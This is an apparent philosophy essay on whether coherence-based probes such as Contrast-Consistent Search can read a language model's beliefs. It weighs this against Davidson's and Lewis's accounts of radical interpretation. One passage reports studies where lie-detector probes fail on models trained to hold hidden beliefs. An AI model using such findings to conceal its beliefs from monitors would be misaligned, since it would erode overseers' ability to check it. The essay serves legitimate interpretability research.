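# Radical interpretation and the parity reply to skepticism about reading beliefs from language models

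## Coherence-based probes and the objection to them

Coherence-based probing reads a language model's beliefs from the numbers the model computes internally, without relying on the text it outputs. A researcher searches those numbers for a feature that behaves as beliefs should, marking a statement's negation as false when it marks the statement as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents the version at the centre of the debate. Critics object that a model can contain many features that behave this way but are not its beliefs. According to the parity reply, people also presume coherence when they ascribe beliefs to one another, so an objection in principle to the probes would also count against ascribing beliefs to people.

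A belief is an attitude to a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, because, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they are consistent with logic and the axioms of probability. For example, someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain today has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain, and if her credences are coherent, she has a credence of 0.75 that it won't. Coherent credences can still be inaccurate, such as a credence of 0.99 that the moon is made of cheese and 0.01 that it isn't.

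### From a sentence to a probe's output

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). To write an answer, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a vast body of writing, adjusting its parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They then train it to give answers that human raters prefer. Neither stage directly trains the model to say what is true. As Burns and colleagues note, a model that imitates human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and training on human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect. Asking a model what it believes is therefore an unreliable way to find out, which is the main reason for examining its internal states.

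A language model splits the sentence "Bats can see" into tokens, say "Bats", "can" and "see", and converts each into a long list of numbers. It then recomputes each list many times, in a series of steps called layers. These lists are the model's activations. At every layer, the list for a token can take in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones, so only the list for "see" can draw on the whole sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reason that if the model works out whether a sentence is true, the result should be present in the activations at the last word, probably in a late layer.

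A probe is a small separate model that takes only those activations as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) to the total. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but suppose there were only two, with values 1.2 and −0.4 at the word "see". A probe with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.2 computes 2.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95. The researcher reads this as the language model's credence that bats can see, or at least as a sign that it believes they can. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person who is considering a claim believes it.

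One way to set a probe's weights is to train it on labelled statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected about 6,000 statements marked true or false, on subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and trained probes to predict the labels. The probes did well on subjects that weren't in their training data. But when Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt them for LLaMA 30b, Meta's 60-layer model, accuracy fell from 81–83% on scientific facts to 37–41% on their negations, which is worse than guessing. Adding the plain facts and some labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not reliably elsewhere.

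Labels have a further drawback that more data won't remove. They record what the researchers know, so a probe trained on them learns to predict the researchers' verdicts. Researchers can label only questions with settled answers. Nobody can write labels for the cases where someone would most like to know what a model believes, such as a contested question in economics or a subject on which the model knows more than its developers.

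### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels. They started from the idea that truth has a structure which "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". One part of that structure is that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a probe whose outputs satisfy this constraint.

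The researcher takes a large set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with each answer. "Can bats see? Yes" is x⁺, and "Can bats see? No" is x⁻. (A plain sentence and its negation, "Bats can see" and "Bats cannot see", serve equally well.) The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations at the last token of each. These differ in at least two ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. To remove the first difference, the method subtracts from every x⁺ activation the average of all the x⁺ activations, and treats the x⁻ activations in the same way. It then trains a probe p to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

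$$[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2 + \min(p(x^+), p(x^-))^2$$

The first term is zero when the two outputs sum to 1, which a probe could achieve by outputting 0.5 for everything. The second term penalizes that solution because it is small only when at least one of the two outputs is close to 0.

Suppose the probe outputs 0.95 for "Bats can see" and 0.05 for "Bats cannot see". The first term is (0.95 − 0.95)² = 0 and the second is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the loss is 0.0025. If it instead outputs 0.7 for both, the first term is (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16 and the second is 0.7² = 0.49, so the loss is 0.65. Training therefore moves the weights away from probes that rate both sentences as likely and towards probes that rate one as likely and the other as unlikely. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25.

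The second term also limits what the outputs can mean. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in some claim. A probe that reproduced this credence would output (0.6, 0.4) and have a loss of 0.16, while an output of (0.99, 0.01) has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs to the extremes whatever the model's own degree of confidence. As Levinstein and Herrmann conclude, a CCS probe could at best show which statements a model believes outright, and its outputs aren't credences even if everything else goes well.

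The first results were encouraging. Burns and colleagues tested six models, all small by present standards, on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test material, CCS was correct on 71.2% of the questions on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. A probe trained with labels, which they treated as the upper limit, reached 83.7%. They also tried putting a string of absurd answers before the questions. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations can hold an answer that the output text does not. However, a string of correct answers had much the same effect on the models' behaviour, which weakens the evidence, because the drop may come from the strangeness of the input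 and have little to do with the falsehoods in it.

### Rival features

In the bat example, suppose the model believes that bats can see, while most people, going by the proverb, think they are blind. A feature that tracks popular opinion would help the model predict what people write, so its activations may well contain one. A probe that picked out this feature would output 0.05 for "Bats can see" and 0.95 for "Bats cannot see". The first term of the loss is (0.05 − 0.05)² = 0 and the second is 0.05² = 0.0025. The total is 0.0025, the same as for the probe that tracked the model's belief.

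Part of this is a harmless ambiguity of sign. A probe that marked every truth as false and every falsehood as true would have the same loss as one that got everything right, since the formula doesn't change when the two outputs are swapped. Burns and colleagues described a remedy. If two statements receive opposite verdicts, one of them must be false, so the sentence that joins them with "and" must also be false, and the probe's verdict on that sentence shows which output means "false". (In their tests they simply took the better of the two ways of reading the outputs, which is why a CCS probe can't score below 50%.) The remedy doesn't help if the probe has found popular opinion instead of the model's belief. The two agree on Paris, penguins and the boiling point of water, and differ only on bats and other subjects that people often get wrong, so swapping the outputs would make the probe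 wrong nearly everywhere.

A rival feature is a property, other than the model's belief, that also yields coherent outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein give the examples "believed by most Westerners", "true and can be easily verifiable" and "true at world w", where w is some complete way things might have been. The objection to coherence-based probes is that belief and its rivals are all coherent, so finding a coherent feature doesn't show that one has found belief. This objection has two forms, which call for different evidence.

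The practical form of the objection is that a particular probe, trained on a particular dataset, picked up the wrong feature. Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached very low losses, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, effectively chance. At the fourth-last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one, so it was detecting the word "not". Subtracting the averages was supposed to hide that difference, but it failed to do so here.

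Levinstein and Herrmann grant that a better way of disguising the grammar probably exists. More demanding tests of coherence would also help. For example, a probe that detects "not" gives about 0.99 to both "Bats can see" and "Bats are blind", since neither contains the word, and its loss on that pair is roughly 1.94. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending the CCS loss along these lines, using several probes at once and sets of related claims instead of single pairs. More recent research on probes in general has had mixed results. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report that probes on large models track truth well and that shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changes what the model does, although they find only moderate coherence. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors, two of them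 activation probes, on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The probes did much worse there than on models merely prompted to lie, and he concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Neither study settles how much a probe can achieve by relying on coherence, but both show that the practical question remains open and that experiments can help answer it.

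On the in-principle form of the objection, no such repair could be enough. Passing coherence tests, however many, could never show that a feature is the model's belief, because something else could pass them all. Levinstein and Herrmann write that "coherence properties alone can't guarantee identification of truth". They argue that for any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1, so "true and easily verifiable" is as coherent as "true".

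The identity is correct but doesn't quite fit the method, because it pairs the condition "true and easily verifiable" with the denial of that whole condition, whereas CCS pairs a sentence with its negation. When a fact is very hard to check, the sentence stating it isn't easily verifiable and its negation isn't true, so a probe for "true and easily verifiable" gives both a low output, say 0.05. The loss is then 0.81 + 0.0025, or about 0.81, which is worse than for the muddled probe at (0.7, 0.7). CCS would therefore rule out this rival on a dataset full of obscure facts but not on a dataset of easy ones. Popular opinion is harder to rule out, at least where a majority leans clearly one way, though it too may fail to be coherent over longer combinations of claims, since most people can accept each of two claims without most accepting both.

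"True at world w" has no such weakness. Take a complete and consistent description of a world in which bats are blind. It makes exactly one of each statement and its negation true, and it handles "and", "or" and "if" just as the actual world does. No test based only on logical relations among the outputs can distinguish truth at that world from actual truth, or from the beliefs of a perfectly consistent believer. The in-principle form of the objection rests on this example, though a model's activations may or may not contain anything so tidy. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can in theory reach the lowest possible CCS loss. They expect the problem to persist for more sophisticated methods, since a capable model will often need to simulate what other people believe, and the simulated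 beliefs will be consistent too.

None of these critics thinks coherence is irrelevant. Herrmann and Levinstein keep it as one of four requirements for something inside a model to count as a belief, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing its output. They also mention in a footnote that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis made coherence a precondition for ascribing any beliefs at all. The parity reply begins from Davidson's and Lewis's work.

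### The parity reply

In the 1970s Davidson and Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out what a person believes, desires and means from evidence that presupposes none of these things. Davidson called this task radical interpretation, and both held that the interpreter has to presume that the person is largely coherent and rational. According to the parity reply, if coherence could never identify belief in a model because something else might be coherent too, then it could never identify belief in a person either. People plainly do have beliefs that others can discover, so on this view the in-principle objection rules out too much to be right.

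Milder remarks in the same spirit are common in the literature. Chalmers answers the complaint that models give too many wrong answers to have beliefs by pointing out that people give many wrong answers too. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, say much the same about models whose answers shift with the framing of a question or violate the probability axioms. These remarks defend systems that are not fully coherent, whereas the parity reply concerns readings that are fully coherent but may still not be readings of belief. The parity reply also does not answer the practical form of the objection, because a probe that detects the word "not" has failed whether or not a similar problem arises for people.

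The strength of the reply depends on what evidence Davidson's and Lewis's interpreters have. If they have only coherence, the comparison with CCS is close. If they also use what a person sees, says and does, the comparison depends on how much this extra evidence narrows down the person's beliefs, and on whether there is comparable evidence for a language model. The second point is disputed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model's goals are often as uncertain as its beliefs, which leaves an observer with little to hold fixed while inferring either one.

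The role of coherence also depends on what belief is. According to interpretationism, to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it, so a presumption of coherence is part of what it is to have a belief. According to representationalism, to have a belief is to have an inner state that has the right content and plays the role of belief. Coherence is then at most evidence of which state that is, in both brains and neural networks.

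## How Davidson's interpreter finds beliefs

Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no dictionary, no bilingual helper and no information about what she thinks. He can observe what she says, what she does and what is happening around her, and from this he has to work out both what her words mean and what she believes. He presumes that she is largely consistent, but he relies at least as much on how her speech varies with her surroundings. Contrast-Consistent Search doesn't use evidence of that kind.

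Davidson wanted to know what makes words mean what they do, not how people actually come to understand one another. He held that because language is a means of communication, speakers must be able to discover what words mean from evidence they share. An interpreter who starts from nothing has only that evidence, so any assumption the interpreter can't do without should show something about what it is to have a language and beliefs.

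### Quine's radical translation

The thought experiment comes from W. V. Quine, who in *Word and Object* (1960) imagined a linguist translating a wholly unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist would have said "Look, a rabbit" in his place, so she tentatively translates his sentence that way and watches whether he uses it when other rabbits appear. She also follows what Quine called the principle of charity, which is that a translation is probably wrong if it has people asserting startlingly false things.

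The evidence doesn't completely settle the translation. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, and a linguist could translate "Gavagai" as referring to those parts if she adjusted her translations of other words to match. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Davidson agreed that several interpretations can fit all the evidence, but he drew a less sceptical conclusion.

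Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, describes several ways Davidson changed Quine's project. Davidson matched sentences with objects and events that the speaker and the interpreter can both observe, whereas Quine matched them with the stimulation of the speaker's senses. Davidson's interpreter produces a theory of the conditions under which each sentence is true, rather than a translation manual like the one Quine's linguist produces. Quine also avoided talk of beliefs and desires, but Davidson treated speaking as something a rational agent does for reasons, so an interpretation of her words has to fit an account of what she believes, what she wants and what else she does.

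### One observation, two unknowns

The interpreter's main evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. To hold a sentence true is to believe that it is true, whatever it means. Someone who watches a witness sign a statement in Hungarian can tell that the witness holds it true without understanding a word of it. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson allowed his interpreter this information at an intermediate stage, on the assumption that the interpreter could get it from more basic facts about behaviour. (He later used decision theory to recover it from a speaker's preferences.)

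Which sentences a speaker holds true depends on what they mean and what she believes. She may hold "Gavagai" true because it means that a rabbit is there and she believes that one is. She would also hold it true if it meant that a cat was there and she had mistaken the rabbit for a cat. Davidson called holding true a "vector of two forces". An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other, but at the start he knows only that she holds the sentence true.

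Davidson's solution is to assume something about the speaker's beliefs and use that to work out what the speaker's words mean. In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), he wrote that making sense of other people "requires us to find a great deal of reason and truth in them".

### The method step by step

Suppose the speaker is Tala. She holds the sentence "Oru" true on Monday at noon, on Tuesday morning and on Wednesday evening. Each time it is raining, and on dry days she rejects the sentence. The interpreter infers that Tala holds "Oru" true when, and only when, it is raining near her. He then assumes that she is mostly right about anything as obvious as the weather. If she holds the sentence true when it is raining, and is usually right, then the sentence is probably true when it is raining. This gives him a statement of its truth conditions:

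(R) "Oru" is true, when Tala says it at time t, if and only if it is raining near her at t.

However, the street outside was also wet on those three days and dry on the others. The observations therefore fit a second assignment just as well:

(W) "Oru" is true, when Tala says it at time t, if and only if the street near her is wet at t.

On Thursday the rain stops, but the street is still wet. Tala looks out of the window and rejects "Oru". If R is correct, she correctly believes that it isn't raining. If W is correct, she believes that the street is dry even though she can see that it's wet. The interpreter could keep W by supposing that she has made a mistake, but she then goes out and steps round the puddles. That is hard to explain if she thinks the street is dry, so he drops W.

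On Friday Tala is indoors with the curtains drawn when a neighbour's sprinkler starts to hit the window. She holds "Oru" true although it isn't raining. The interpreter could revise R, so that the sentence is true whenever water is hitting a window, or he could keep R and ascribe a false belief to her. Tala picks up an umbrella, opens the door, sees the sprinkler under a clear sky, puts the umbrella back and rejects "Oru". The best explanation is that she thought it was raining and found out that it wasn't. The interpreter couldn't have identified this error on Monday, because he needed a reasonably settled meaning for the sentence before he could say she was wrong to hold it true. As more evidence comes in, he keeps adjusting his accounts of what her sentences mean and what she believes, so he may later count as false a belief he first counted as true, if that makes better sense of her as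 a whole.

Tala can produce an unlimited number of sentences, so the interpreter also needs rules that give the truth conditions of a sentence from its parts. Suppose she holds "Oru ne" true just when she rejects "Oru". He can try the rule that a sentence with "ne" added is true if and only if the original isn't. With similar rules for names, verbs and words like "and", a finite theory can yield a statement like R for every sentence in the language. Davidson took the form of these theories from the logician Alfred Tarski, who assumed that the translations were already known and used them to define truth. Davidson's interpreter can't assume any translations, so Davidson started from truth and used it to explain meaning. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he proposed that the theory will give the right meanings if its statements, taken together, best fit the evidence about which sentences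 people hold true.

A statement of this kind can be true without giving the meaning. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green, but the German sentence isn't about grass. The interpreter would discover this mismatch when a speaker pointed at snow and said "Das ist weiss", because a theory on which "weiss" applies to green things would make the remark false. The interpreter can't discover other mismatches this way. Critics of Davidson pointed out that one can add "and the earth moves" to the conditions for a word without making any of the theory's statements false. "Oru" would then be true if and only if it is raining and the earth moves. Davidson replied that the statements must be laws, which also hold for things speakers might have said but didn't. Ludwig finds this insufficient, and it doesn't exclude additions such as "and 2 + 2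 = 4", which is true in every possible case. The interpreter's best reason for leaving out such additions is that nothing Tala does suggests she is thinking about arithmetic when it rains.

### Coherence and correspondence

When the interpreter read "ne" as "not", he assumed that Tala doesn't hold both a sentence and its negation true. He also assumed that she is usually right about the weather when he read "Oru" as a sentence about rain. Davidson at first grouped both assumptions under charity and later separated them into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. His principle of coherence requires agreement with logic and probability, and it also requires the speaker to act reasonably for the most part, for instance by taking an umbrella if she thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry.

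Davidson sometimes formulated correspondence as agreement between the speaker and the interpreter, and sometimes as the truth of most of the sentences the speaker holds true. In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* (2004), Ludwig argues that the correct version is that the speaker's beliefs, particularly those that respond to her surroundings, are largely true. Only this version gives the interpreter a way into the circle of belief and meaning. If Tala's beliefs about her surroundings are mostly true, then a belief she has when and only when it rains is probably about rain.

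The interpreter couldn't have worked out from coherence alone that "Oru" means that it is raining. Suppose it means that the sun is shining. Then whenever it rains, Tala believes that the sun is shining, and whenever the sun shines, she believes that it isn't. "Oru ne" is still the negation of "Oru", and she never accepts both, so her beliefs about the weather are consistent but nearly always wrong. Only correspondence gives the interpreter a reason to reject this reading. The rival feature "true at world w" raises the same problem for a probe.

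The interpreter and CCS also use coherence for different purposes. A researcher training a CCS probe already knows which sentences negate each other, and uses coherence to look for the model's beliefs. Davidson's interpreter uses coherence to discover which word means "not". He looks at the weather to find out what the sentences are about, and so what Tala believes.

Neither principle requires the interpreter to treat Tala as right or consistent about everything. Davidson came to prefer "optimizing" agreement to "maximizing" it, because there is no useful way to count beliefs and so no clear sense in which most of them could be true. The interpreter can withdraw any particular ascription he based on charity, as he might if Tala turned out to be short-sighted. But according to Davidson, he can't give up the general presumption of charity and still be interpreting her.

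### Why Davidson thought charity was not optional

Davidson held that an interpreter can't find out what a speaker believes without presuming that the speaker is largely rational. In "Radical Interpretation" he argued that an interpreter who can't find a set of beliefs that is largely consistent and true by his own standards has no reason to think that the creature has beliefs at all. This presumption, called "charity", is neither generosity toward the speaker nor an empirical claim that people happen to be sensible, which research might refute. To test that empirical claim, someone would have to find out what people believe without presuming that they are largely rational, and then check how consistent and accurate the beliefs are. Davidson denied that the first step is possible. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, likewise takes the lesson of Davidson's work to be that charity "is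 not optional".

The argument for coherence starts from the fact that having one belief requires having many others. Ludwig gives the example of someone who believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer. She must also believe that guns are artefacts that fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside them, that desks are solid, and so on. If she denied all of this, or accepted it and its opposite equally, there would be no reason to say that her belief was about a gun in a drawer. Incoherence therefore makes a belief less reasonable, and enough of it removes the grounds for saying which belief it is.

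Ludwig says that this argument alone shows only that an agent needs some minimal coherence, which leaves room for many inconsistent beliefs and a lot of bad reasoning. To support the stronger claim that an agent must be largely coherent, he asks what we would say about a creature whose attitudes became more and more disordered. It would gradually become less clear that the creature was an agent at all, though no exact point marks the change. This argument relies on how people would apply the concept of an agent, so someone with different intuitions could resist it.

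Davidson's argument for correspondence is weaker. In "Thought and Talk" he held that a person must have endless true beliefs about a thing before she can have any belief about it, true or false. He also imagined an omniscient interpreter, who would use charity like any other and so find that the speaker mostly agreed with him. Since all his beliefs are true, most of hers would be true as well. Davidson later regretted the example. It presupposes that an omniscient being using charity could interpret any speaker, which is close to the point at issue. His more general argument was that language exists for communication, so others must be able to discover a speaker's meanings from public evidence, and an interpreter couldn't do this unless the speaker were mostly right about her surroundings.

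Ludwig replies that it is enough for communication if people could interpret a speaker who shares most of their beliefs and can express much the same things. Davidson needs the stronger claim that any possible speaker could correctly interpret any other in any circumstances. Without it, the argument doesn't rule out Descartes's victim of an evil demon, who reasons perfectly but is wrong about almost everything around her. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* makes a related complaint, that Davidson's views about the mind rest on a persistent confidence that interpretation is possible and comes first.

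Real interpreters can also use knowledge that Davidson didn't allow his interpreter. A person interpreting another human knows from her own case how human minds work, and knows that the other has a similar body and environment. Ludwig argues that this knowledge can narrow down the interpretations even if Davidson's argument for correspondence fails. In a reply to critics, he also objects that people apply concepts such as belief to others on the basis of behaviour, but to themselves directly. If so, there may be more to having a belief than the role these concepts play in interpreting others, and something required for interpretation needn't be required for having beliefs.

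### Grandy's principle of humanity

Richard Grandy proposed the best-known amendment to charity in 1973. He imagined Paul, who has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with the martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass. The only person at the party who is drinking a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. An interpreter who tried only to make Paul's beliefs true would take the remark to be about the man in the garden. But Paul has no idea that this man exists, so it makes far more sense to say that he has a false belief about the man in front of him.

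Grandy concluded that an interpreter should prefer the interpretation that lets us explain the utterance, even if it makes the speaker wrong. He called this the principle of humanity. Lewis's version of charity is similar, since it ascribes the beliefs the interpreter would have had in the subject's place.

Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, doubts that humanity adds much to what Davidson already said. Davidson told interpreters to make speakers right as far as possible, subject to what they know about explicable error and the effects of social conditioning. With that qualification, charity gives the right result about Paul, as it did for Tala when she heard the sprinkler. This is a fair defence of Davidson, but the example shows how much the qualification contains. To decide which errors are explicable, the interpreter needs to know what Paul can see, what he has had a chance to learn and how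 people usually form beliefs. Checking Paul's beliefs for consistency wouldn't help, because a belief about the man in the garden could be just as consistent with his other beliefs.

### McGinn's objection

Colin McGinn argues that interpretation doesn't depend on charity. Some of the ancients believed that the stars are holes in a dome that let through light from a fire beyond it. This belief is completely wrong, but modern readers can easily tell that it is about the stars. McGinn infers that an interpreter can identify what a belief is about without assuming that the speaker is right.

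Malpas answers that the error is smaller than it looks. The ancients knew where to look for the stars and how to identify them, and they knew that stars appear as points of light. These true beliefs, and the practices that went with them, made their mistaken theory a theory about the stars. Critics of Davidson can reply that, on causal theories of reference, a causal connection between a word and an object can fix what the word refers to, however little speakers know about the object. Malpas accepts that this may be so for particular words but denies that it could be so for all of them at once. Someone who was wrong about nearly everything would give an interpreter very little basis for saying what any of her beliefs were. So although the ancients were badly wrong about the stars, their example doesn't show that interpretation could begin without presuming any true beliefs.

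McGinn also proposes that the interpreter start with perceptual experience. If a speaker's eyes are open and a rabbit is running through her line of vision, the interpreter can suppose that she has an experience as of a running rabbit, even before he knows anything detailed about her beliefs or desires. If this works, he can start without presuming that her beliefs are true.

Christopher Peacocke answered this proposal in the London Review of Books, in a 1986 review of the collection *Truth and Interpretation*. In his example, several people look at the same object, and their eyes may be working equally well. One, who doesn't know modern culture, sees an upright plank with a board attached. Another sees a noticeboard, a third sees a notice in English that he can't read, and a fourth sees a sign warning of danger and forbidding her to cross a line. To find out which experience each person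 has, the interpreter has to consider what they go on to do. That depends on their beliefs and desires, so he can't complete the account of experience before moving on to belief.

The reply works against the order in which McGinn proceeds, and the same difficulty arises with Tala. Even if she was standing at the window with her eyes open on Monday, that wouldn't show whether she was attending to the rain or to the wet street. But Peacocke thinks Davidson was wrong to leave experience out. Someone reaches to the left for a glass because she sees it on the left, and her experience can also make it reasonable for her to believe it is there. Peacocke therefore wants the interpreter to work out experience, belief, desire, intention and meaning together. This gives McGinn part of what he wanted, since information about what a speaker can perceive constrains which beliefs the interpreter can attribute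 to her, though it can't replace the rest of the evidence.

### Whether coherence is necessary or sufficient for belief

If Davidson's argument succeeds, a subject can have beliefs only if its beliefs as a whole are largely coherent, though some may contradict each other. The case for this requirement is better than the case for correspondence, because it rests on how beliefs depend on one another for their content and doesn't assume that every speaker can interpret every other. Someone who rejects Ludwig's intuitions about disordered agents would accept only a weaker requirement, that each belief needs some coherent beliefs around it.

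The argument doesn't make coherence sufficient for belief. The reading on which Tala takes rain for sunshine is coherent, but she doesn't have those beliefs. A novel can also be coherent without anyone believing it. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Davidson argued that a belief that coheres with a large body of other beliefs is probably true, because beliefs get their content partly from their causes in the world. That claim applies only to things that are already beliefs. He later added a further requirement, arguing that a creature can have beliefs only if it and another creature respond to each other and to a shared object, which he called triangulation.

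Davidson never thought that coherence alone could identify a person's beliefs, so a critic of coherence-based probes can accept everything he said about coherence. To use Davidson's work against this critic, a defender of the parity reply would have to show that the interpreter's other evidence still fits more than one account of what a person believes, and that only a presumption like charity can rule out the wrong ones.

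## Lewis's problem: from physical facts to beliefs

Davidson's interpreter can watch Tala and listen to her, but he never looks inside her head. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) replied to Davidson by imagining an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person, including everything that happens in the brain. Lewis then asked how those facts could make one account of the person's beliefs correct and another incorrect.

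### The facts about Karl

Lewis starts from P, the whole truth about a man called Karl as a physical system. P includes how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him and which chemicals he absorbs, along with the same information about each of his parts, down to the charge of every particle. It also includes his physical history and the causal dependences among these facts, so it settles how his arm would have moved if different light had entered his eyes. P leaves out any description in terms of thought or meaning. It includes the path Karl's fingers follow when he signs a cheque, but not the fact that he is signing it, because signing depends partly on what he intends.

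The problem is to get from P to three further sets of facts:

- Ao is what Karl believes and desires, expressed in our language, with a degree and a time for each attitude. It might include that at noon on Monday he believes to degree 0.9 that a lion is present.
- Ak is what he believes and desires, expressed in his own language. It might include that at noon on Monday he believes to degree 0.9 whatever he would express with "Ionlay!"
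- M is what his sentences mean, and above all the conditions under which each one is true.

Karl's sentences are in Pig Latin, but the interpreter can't assume they are disguised English. She could know that Karl believes what "Ionlay!" expresses without knowing what it expresses.

### Fixing beliefs and finding them out

Lewis's question about Karl was "how do the facts determine these facts?" He wasn't describing a way to learn about Karl, and nobody could collect P. He wrote of a mighty knower who works out Karl's beliefs from P only to dramatize the question. He took for granted that two people who were exactly alike in P couldn't differ in what they believe, desire or mean. So if P and the right constraints left two interpretations tied, no hidden fact would make one of them correct, and Karl's beliefs would to that extent be indeterminate.

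A probe, by contrast, is a way of finding something out. An account of what makes Karl's beliefs what they are doesn't show that any method of detecting beliefs works, just as an account of what temperature is doesn't show that any particular thermometer works. So a defender of the parity reply can't answer the in-principle objection just by citing Lewis's view that physical facts determine what people believe. Lewis's interpreter has all of P, while a CCS probe receives only the activations at one word in one layer.

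The same difference limits what the critics can conclude when a coherence test fails to separate two features. A researcher who knows only the CCS loss can't tell a model's belief from a rival feature such as popular opinion, but other facts about the model may still make one of the two its belief. For example, the model might rely on that feature whenever it plans an action and use the other only to predict what people will write.

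### Charity and rationalization

Lewis took his constraints from common sense, which he called our general theory of persons. It consists of platitudes about how people's beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another, to what they perceive and to what they do. The theory partly defines belief, because a system of states counts as someone's beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to the theory. It also makes the empirical claim that almost every human being has such a system, though Karl could have turned out to have no beliefs at all. Lewis kept scientific discoveries out of the theory because he thought that including them would change the subject from belief.

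He listed six constraints, of which charity and rationalization do most to settle what Karl believes. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. A crude version would simply give Karl her own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allow it. Lewis preferred a version that makes allowances for Karl's different experience. It requires that there be some common inductive method, I, that leads from our life histories of evidence to approximately our beliefs, and from Karl's to approximately the beliefs in Ao. There must also be some common system of basic values, V, that would yield approximately our desires given our beliefs, and approximately Karl's desires given his. Writing E for evidence, B for beliefs and D for desires:

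$$I(E_{\text{us}}) \approx B_{\text{us}} \quad \text{and} \quad I(E_{\text{Karl}}) \approx B_{\text{Karl}}$$

$$V(B_{\text{us}}) \approx D_{\text{us}} \quad \text{and} \quad V(B_{\text{Karl}}) \approx D_{\text{Karl}}$$

Lewis didn't specify the inductive method. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, infers from Lewis's other writings that he had in mind something close to conditionalization, the rule of updating credences on new evidence by Bayes's theorem.

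Suppose that a brown mushroom grows near Karl's village. The interpreter has heard of one person who ate it and fell ill, while Karl has seen three people eat it and stay well. Both started with a credence of 0.2 that the mushroom is poisonous. Both also think that half the people who eat a poisonous mushroom fall ill, and that one in a hundred people who eat a harmless one fall ill from other causes. The interpreter's credence should now be (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 0.93. Karl's should be (0.2 × 0.5³) / (0.2 × 0.5³ + 0.8 × 0.99³), or about 0.03. Under crude charity, the interpreter would attribute her own credence of 0.93 to Karl. Under the improved version, she attributes a confident mistake to him, a credence of 0.03, because her own method would have led her to it if she had seen only what he has.

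The improved principle would be far too easy to satisfy if any rule could count as an inductive method, since someone could always invent one that leads from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to any beliefs whatever. Even conditionalization allows very different beliefs on the same evidence. If Karl had started with a credence of 0.99 that the mushroom is poisonous, the same three meals would have lowered it only to 0.93. His credences would have been coherent throughout, and he would have followed the same rule for learning from evidence. But he had no reason to be nearly certain before he had seen anyone eat the mushroom, and that counts against this history. Elliott therefore takes charity to constrain both the beliefs an interpreter may ascribe to Karl before he receives any evidence and how he changes them afterwards.

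The principle holds only "approximately" because Karl's upbringing may have affected his inductive method and his basic values. He may never have learned to beware of hasty generalization, for example, or he may have come to like raw eel. Common sense doesn't tell us exactly how training has such effects, so Lewis ignored them as an idealization and warned against applying the principle too strictly.

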